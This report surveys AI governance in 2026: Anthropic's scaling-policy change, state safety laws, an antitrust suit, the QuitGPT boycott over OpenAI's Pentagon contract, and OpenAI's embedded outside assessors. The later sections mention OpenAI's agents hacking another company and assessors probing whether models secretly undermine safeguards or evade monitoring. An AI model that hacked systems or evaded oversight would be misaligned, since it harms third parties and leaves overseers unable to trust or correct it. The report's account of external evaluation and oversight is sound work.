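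Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, but argued that the company would still face consequences. Labs and governments now have less reason to believe any lab's promise to slow down, and they would need such promises if they ever wanted to slow down together. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that these policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

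Karnofsky's point about pressure also supports a remedy that Anthropic didn't choose. Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the consequence of crossing the threshold, but it could instead have let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed it. A pause would have been no cheaper, but the people who stood to lose money wouldn't have been the ones deciding. Karnofsky stands to gain from Anthropic's success, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But his argument doesn't depend on anyone trusting him, and he agrees with the critics that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

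### Why a rule for everyone changes the choice

A payoff table shows how a lab can prefer a pause by everyone to a race and still refuse to pause alone. Harbour and Kestrel, the hypothetical labs from earlier, have each trained a model that can break into hospital computers, and neither has a working safeguard. Each can pause for six months or carry on. A lab that pauses alone loses $6 billion in sales to the other. Each lab that carries on also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both, and each lab counts that added risk as a $4 billion loss to itself. The table gives Harbour's result first and Kestrel's second, in billions of dollars.

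| | Kestrel pauses | Kestrel carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour pauses | 0, 0 | −10, +2 |
| Harbour carries on | +2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If Kestrel pauses, Harbour gains $2 billion by carrying on and nothing by pausing. If Kestrel carries on, Harbour loses $8 billion by carrying on and $10 billion by pausing. Whatever Kestrel does, Harbour does better by carrying on, and the same is true for Kestrel. So both carry on and lose $8 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if both had paused.

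A law that binds both labs removes the two outcomes in which one pauses alone. Harbour then only has to compare a joint pause with a joint race, and the pause is $8 billion better. A large enough fine would also work. In this example, carrying on is always worth $2 billion more than pausing, so a fine of $3 billion would stop both labs and a fine of $1 million would stop neither.

This table isn't enough to support Anthropic's argument, though. When Harbour pauses alone, it loses money, but the hospitals are better off because one of the two dangerous models is no longer in use. To conclude that a lone pause makes the world less safe, Anthropic must also claim that Kestrel would take over Harbour's customers and staff, or that Harbour's safety research and influence outweigh the danger its own model adds. That may be true of Anthropic, but any lab would like to believe the same about itself.

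Karnofsky thinks the real situation is worse than the table suggests. If Kestrel's managers saw no danger and expected the new model to bring in $3 billion of new business, they would value a race at $3 billion and a joint pause at nothing. Kestrel would then refuse any voluntary agreement, however well Harbour designed it, and only a government could make it stop.

### Laws that leave the rules to the companies

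Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework therefore faces legal penalties as well as bad publicity. But the company writes the framework itself, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

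New York's RAISE Act takes effect January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

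Audits should make it harder for a company to misreport its own tests, but their value also depends on the rules the auditor checks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate, thinner frameworks for legal purposes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher found that it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, she writes, because it is so easy to follow.

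OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI models. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found these differences:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical ability in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such rule |
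| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Internal safety group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are enough | Does not have this responsibility |
| Models that OpenAI uses only internally | Covered | Mostly not covered |

A careful lawyer would recommend keeping OpenAI's fuller safety document voluntary and separate from its legal one. If a state can fine a company for missing its own targets, ambitious targets in the legal document expose the company to more fines than a rival that aimed low, so it has a reason to include only easy ones. Keeping the ambitious goals in a voluntary document can protect them, because the company might otherwise lower them to avoid fines. But it also lets OpenAI drop its most important rule, to stop development at the critical level, without breaking the law on frameworks.

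### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy writer, has defended SB 53's reluctance to prescribe safety standards. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, so people who understand it should lead. By November 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the companies concerned, according to the biographical note on Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*.

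Anthropic's experience supports his view. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve beforehand. If a lab can't keep its own tests unchanged for a year, a legislature is unlikely to write tests that remain useful for five years.

Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but denies that this leaves only the companies to write them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies, under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private bodies, which would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Labs might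 choose the most lenient body, much as banks shopped around for generous credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it didn't propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei, by contrast, had called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. In his November essay he argued that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

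Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that compulsory risk reports would achieve much on their own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic has already shown with its compliance framework that it will write one document for the law and a different one "for real".

### Proposals for shared limits

By autumn 2026 the two leading labs were both asking for limits that would apply to everyone. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow how quickly they make models more capable so that safety work could keep up. He wants governments to help companies in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, a lab would have to show at each checkpoint that a model had certain safety properties before taking it further.

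In November Amodei also proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, under which a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

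A 14-day delay is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six delays of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six delays of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Still, a lab that accepts a short delay alone, and offers to accept a longer one if its rivals must do the same, is behaving as the payoff table would predict.

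On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They asked other labs to join OpenAI in saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The limits would rise as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, following an essay Jakub Pachocki had published eight days earlier. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

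OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other tests, to compare one lab's models with another's. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight possibilities, so lower is better. Any lab can calculate it, and labs that used the same text could compare results directly. The text would have to be secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well.

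Labs could easily get round a limit based on perplexity alone, because they can make a model much more capable after it has learned to predict text, for example by training it on difficult problems or giving it longer to reason. If Google's account is correct, Deep Think more than doubled a puzzle score without changing the underlying model. The other tests would therefore matter most, and the labs would have to agree on them too.

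### The lawsuit over slowing down

US antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

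The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Several chief executives can publicly favour a slowdown without having made a deal, and companies may lobby together for a law that restricts all of them. A private arrangement to delay new models would be much riskier, even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

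In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators on what labs may discuss. Guidance would help labs share test methods and accident reports, but it would help less with agreements to hold back a product. A lab that wants its rivals to pause too would take less legal risk by asking Congress for a pause than by proposing one to them directly.

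## The ChatGPT boycott after the Pentagon contract

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and it grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI negotiated changes to the contract within three days, and by the end of the year it had more users than ever. Customers who boycott a product in protest generally don't risk an antitrust suit, as labs do when they agree to hold one back, because the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) that the First Amendment protects peaceful political boycotts.

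### The refusal and the contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained by suing. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend these deals across its classified networks. Anthropic had no general objection to military work, since its models were already running on some of those networks, as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight.

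On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually gives to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Altman, who had supported Anthropic's stand, announced that OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal with the same core protections. Many users accused him of opportunism, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

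Dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January, a month before the Pentagon contract, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, and that the US immigration enforcement agency screened résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The contract gave them a much bigger audience.

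Altman answered questions about the deal on X that weekend. He admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On Monday, March 2, he wrote in a message to staff, which he also posted publicly, that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He was apologising for the haste and the appearance, but he kept defending the contract itself to employees, while calling the backlash "really painful", according to *OpenAI changes course on Pentagon deal following backlash*.

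### What the amendment changed

OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The table compares the wording it gave on February 28 with the additions of March 2.

| | February 28 | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | Also no intentional domestic surveillance |
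| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them by itself where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "affirmed" they won't use the service, but OpenAI published no clause on this |

The rule on bought data is the biggest gain. Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records, some of them Americans'. Under the February wording, the office could argue that records on open sale weren't "private information". The March wording plainly bars an analyst from using OpenAI's model to trace where particular Americans went. But if she asks for a foreign suspect's contacts and some are Americans, the office can say that it never set out to track them. Intelligence officials call this incidental collection, and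 the government has long held that it is legal.

Critics therefore concentrated on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official called them a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Some critics had interests of their own. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Brad Carson, a former Army official who doubted that the contract excluded the NSA, co-founded a political group that Anthropic helps fund. But anyone can read the two words for themselves, and OpenAI could settle Carson's doubt by publishing the clause.

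The amendment did not change the rule on weapons. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some weapon, that rule would no longer cover it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, but the published text fixes the version of only one policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The company relies more on technical limits. It supplies the models only through its own cloud service, so a drone that has to work without a connection couldn't use them. It also runs its own filters on the models and has security-cleared staff involved. These limits may well protect more than the contract's wording does, but they have to work inside an organisation that OpenAI doesn't run. Altman told employees on March 3 that the military alone makes operational decisions, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman*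 (2026).

In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of the contract, among papers released to The Intercept, asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the signed agreement doesn't include it. The request for the papers had asked for final documents only, and none of them was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public still can't check whether the signed agreement includes the clause.

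It's also unclear how much credit the boycott deserves for the amendment. OpenAI's own employees had publicly questioned the deal, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, and lawyers had been scrutinizing the published text. Altman said he had added the passage on bought data because there was "so much focus on this". Detailed criticism probably determined what changed, though the people deleting the app may have sped up the process. Boycotts often work through publicity more than lost sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, the sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that the targets were more likely to give way when the news media paid a lot of attention.

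In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, QuitGPT's organisers demand that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the industry's political funds. They also want verified refusals to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The amendment partly met the demand on surveillance but did not address donations.

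### A percentage without a base

The most widely repeated figure came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, to almost four times the previous day's number. Lee didn't give the number of uninstalls, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the loss was trivial or serious. If the app had 100 million American users and 5,000 deleted it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would mean 14,750 extra deletions, or about 0.015% of users. If 500,000 normally deleted it, the same rise would mean almost 1.5 million extra deletions, or about 1.5% of users.

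A more useful figure in Lee's post is the average for the four days from February 28 to March 3, when daily uninstalls were 200% above those of the previous month, or three times the usual rate. The app lost as many installations in those four days as it normally loses in twelve, so the protest added roughly eight ordinary days' worth of deletions, which is noticeable but not a collapse. People who delete the app can also keep their subscription or continue using ChatGPT in a web browser.

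The fall in new downloads was smaller than it looked, because most of Saturday's drop only reversed a jump on Friday. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14% on the Friday, fell 13% on the Saturday and fell another 5% on the Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. The number of Americans using the app each day fell 13% on the Saturday, but Lee put it only 2% below the previous week.

Claude grew quickly from a small base. Its US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days, and on Saturday it reached the top of Apple's US App Store. On March 2, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But that chart reflects how fast an app is attracting downloads, not how many people use it, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. Worldwide, Claude's daily users rose 10% that Monday and ChatGPT's rose 3%, so ChatGPT gained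 about 18 times as many users as Claude.

### Who counted as a participant

In the first week of March, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants. According to Fox 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. A person who signed the pledge and shared two posts could presumably be counted three times, and someone who had never used ChatGPT could be counted for sharing one post.

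The growth in the campaign's totals also suggests that it changed its counting method. Around February 12 it reported 17,000 sign-ups on its website. Later that month it claimed 700,000 pledges, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026), which couldn't verify the number. That was before the Pentagon deal, so more than a quarter of the 2.5 million had nothing to do with the contract. By June the claim had reached four million. The campaign said on its website that it relied on signatures, "share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

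ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. Even if all 2.5 million participants were separate people who used ChatGPT and left for good, OpenAI lost 0.28% of its users. The organisers estimate that just over 200,000 subscriptions were cancelled. At $20 a month, those would have brought in $12 million a quarter, roughly 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The organisers also say the cancellations cut the company's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so nobody can observe such a fall.

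### What lasted

There is no obvious effect of the boycott in OpenAI's later user counts. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, lists the weekly user counts that OpenAI has announced: 800 million in October 2025, over 900 million in February 2026, over a billion at the end of August, and 1.2 billion in the autumn. Growth slowed after February, from about 25 million users a month to about 17 million, before it sped up. Over six months, the slower pace added about 50 million fewer users than the earlier pace would have. That shortfall is twenty times the number of participants QuitGPT claimed in March, so the boycott could directly explain at most a small part of it. Some of the slowdown may not be real, because OpenAI announces round thresholds.

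The numbers of paying customers are harder to compare. OpenAI reported more than 50 million in February and more than 100 million in December, but the February figure left out business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Adding the nine million business users that OpenAI also announced in February gives about 59 million, so the increase was closer to 70% than 100%. OpenAI's revenue rose by around half between the second and third quarters (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*).

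The QuitGPT boycott cannot explain most of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. If all of Anthropic's customers had paid $20 a month, they would have accounted for only $2.4 billion of its $17 billion in third-quarter revenue. The rest must come from customers who spend far more, mainly businesses. PYMNTS cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that partly credits Claude's popular coding tool. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* noted in the same week as the boycott that Claude had already been doing very well with businesses.

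Advertising helped Claude too. In February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude was 42nd in the App Store before the commercials and in the top ten from then on. That doesn't quite fit Lee's report that Claude climbed more than 20 places in the week before it reached first, but she also reports that it had risen from 124th in late January. In both accounts, much of the climb came before the Pentagon dispute.

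Individual customers also had mixed motives. Attack of the Fanboy describes Alfred Stephen, a freelance developer in Singapore who cancelled after hearing about Brockman's donation. He was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and meandering replies, so he might have left anyway.

None of these figures comes from a study that separates the boycott's effect from everything else that happened that month, and Lee only matched dates. A researcher could estimate the effect better by comparing cancellations over the next six months in places where many people saw the campaign and similar places where few did. OpenAI has the records needed for this, but QuitGPT doesn't. The evidence so far is consistent with a sharp protest that lasted about a week and had little effect on OpenAI's size. It doesn't rule out slower damage, such as to the company's reputation among people who had not yet chosen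 a chatbot.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon is also a customer, and it punished Anthropic much harder than the public punished OpenAI. In March the government formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it stop contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic sued over both designations, and in August a federal court in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

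In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whereas the law in the California case requires the risk to come from an adversary. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations, even if the company meant no harm. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

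If the ruling stands, a lab can count as a security risk for building its own limits into a model. Anthropic could withstand this, given its size and a surge of goodwill. A smaller lab that relied on government work would have to weigh an uncertain gain in subscribers against a nearly certain loss of contracts.

### Whom the market protects

Research on corporate misconduct suggests that companies pay heavily for some harms and lightly for others, depending on who suffers. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. It measured how far each company's value fell as the news came out, subtracted the part that only corrected the inflated price and the part that fines and lawsuits explained, and treated the rest as lost reputation. For every dollar by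 which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation, so reputation made up about two-thirds of the total loss.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, did a similar exercise for companies that broke pollution laws. The companies' share prices also fell, but by about as much as the fines, damages and clean-up costs would explain, leaving little or no loss to attribute to reputation.

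The usual explanation is that reputation disciplines a company through the people who do business with it. If a paint maker lies to its lenders, they will doubt everything else in its accounts and charge more interest, and its suppliers will want payment in advance. Those new terms protect them and make the lie expensive. If the company also dumps solvent into a river, the families downstream have no terms to change, because they never did business with it, and its customers still get the same paint at the same price. Unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for the damage, dumping the solvent may be profitable.

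The two studies aren't perfectly comparable. "Lost reputation" is whatever loss the researchers couldn't explain otherwise, so it may include other costs, such as managers' distraction. Fraud also misleads the investors who set the share price, so they may react especially strongly. But the difference between $2.71 and roughly nothing is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Some harms from AI fall on customers. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, or a chatbot leaks its users' conversations, they can switch to a competitor, and other customers will hear about it. Deaths of ChatGPT users can also drive customers away, because parents who read about them can keep their own children off the product. Most users pay nothing, which weakens the threat of leaving, though OpenAI has begun selling advertisements in ChatGPT and so loses a little revenue when they go.

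Many of the harms that most worry critics fall on people who aren't customers. They can complain, but they have no business to withdraw. If the Pentagon tracks someone with OpenAI's software, the Pentagon is the customer, and it may want the ability that hurts her. The people shot in Tumbler Ridge didn't have to use ChatGPT to be affected by what OpenAI did about the killer's account. The same is true of a trainee an employer never hired, or a woman whose face someone puts into a fake video.

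In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, the historian Rutger Bregman argued that great boycotts succeeded because anyone could switch brands. Leaving ChatGPT was easy too, since Claude and Gemini do much the same job, which probably explains why so many people joined QuitGPT so quickly. But each person who left accepted a small inconvenience almost entirely for the benefit of strangers, which is a weak reason to stay away for long. OpenAI was also gaining new users faster than the campaign could persuade existing ones to leave.

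The law can give customers a stronger reason to hold a lab to account. When a lab's agent loses a hospital's bookings, the patients who miss their scans aren't the lab's customers. If a court makes the hospital compensate them, the hospital bears the loss and can demand a refund or a safer product, or switch suppliers. Military and police customers are much less likely to face such claims, because governments often have immunity from them and can keep the evidence secret.

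## Employees, watchdogs and outside assessors

If a company's problems stay hidden, customers can't leave over them and regulators can't investigate them. Most of what the public knows about what happens inside frontier labs comes from the labs themselves, employees who speak out, and the few outsiders the labs let in. In November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside an AI company for a time to check its safety claims.

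### Altman's promise

Anthropic was the first to pledge that independent evaluators could work inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI, whose agents had hacked another company that summer, soon matched the pledge. On September 12 Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea", as Turner, Scorah and Koch quote him. This was loosely worded for a promise, but people inside OpenAI took it as one. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there at the time, later described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, he says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to far more, and nobody had a good answer.

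Labs had previously let outsiders test a model mostly when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A lab uses a model internally long before the public does, so the model can do harm before any outsider has seen it. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and outsiders cannot learn about those by testing only the model.

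On September 22 OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because announcing a flaw early helps attackers, but here OpenAI was setting the terms for assessments of itself.

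### What each assessor may do

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training when a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

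The terms in the table come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press accounts.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May see | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data, test results and monitoring records | Saved versions of one model from the run, with transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further definition |
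| May talk to | Staff OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | No staff listed in OpenAI's summary of its access | Researchers OpenAI provides to explain context | OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings |
| May publish | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms | A report on released models only | Findings as the work goes on |
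| OpenAI may withhold | Material that is infeasible or risky to share, or that is its intellectual property, but not material that is merely unflattering | Anything outside the chosen run and the agreed access | Any extra access Transluce asks for, and confidential details in its report | Not spelled out |

Some of these terms protect the assessors. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. It will list every request for access that OpenAI refused, and it will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter and can halt a release. Transluce's public report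 can reduce trust in OpenAI, but the unredacted one could matter more because the committee can order the company to act.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee with bad news about her manager.

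OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves individual assessors in many cases and gives each group different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms are public and support the magazine's objection.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The company has good reasons for some of the limits. An assessor who copied a model's weights or described a new training method to a rival could do serious damage, and METR works with Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But employees pose the same risk, and OpenAI manages it with contracts, access controls and security checks that could cover a few dozen assessors too.

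In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and its staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence a decision while they were still negotiating. Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

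The two accounts largely agree on what Apollo has, but disagree about whether it is enough. Apollo is supposed to test four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's models have never tried to undermine their safeguards while in use by staff. Transcripts from training can't establish that, however many Apollo reads, and they may not settle questions about training either. If a model makes such an attempt in one task out of 100,000, an assessor who reads 20,000 transcripts has only an 18% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful, because OpenAI could no longer present the assessment as a clean bill of health.

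OpenAI has not kept the promise as Altman worded it, but it has given outsiders much more access than they had before. After the summer's hack, three researchers from METR and another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, a total of 18 working days. Apollo's team will spend about 500 working days. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the earlier investigation and supplied data on only one week of the incident.

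ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord asks only for an independent evaluator, a standard the programme plausibly meets. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets a higher standard, recommending continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate concerns. The Apollo pilot ends after four months and the Transluce pilot after six weeks, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027.

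### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the best public evidence of what the company gives evaluators in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims it didn't intend. METR reviewed that judgement in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

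METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion could become false as soon as its models improve, even if nothing else changes.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the strongest argument for letting outsiders in, because someone who read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way to tell from the report. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

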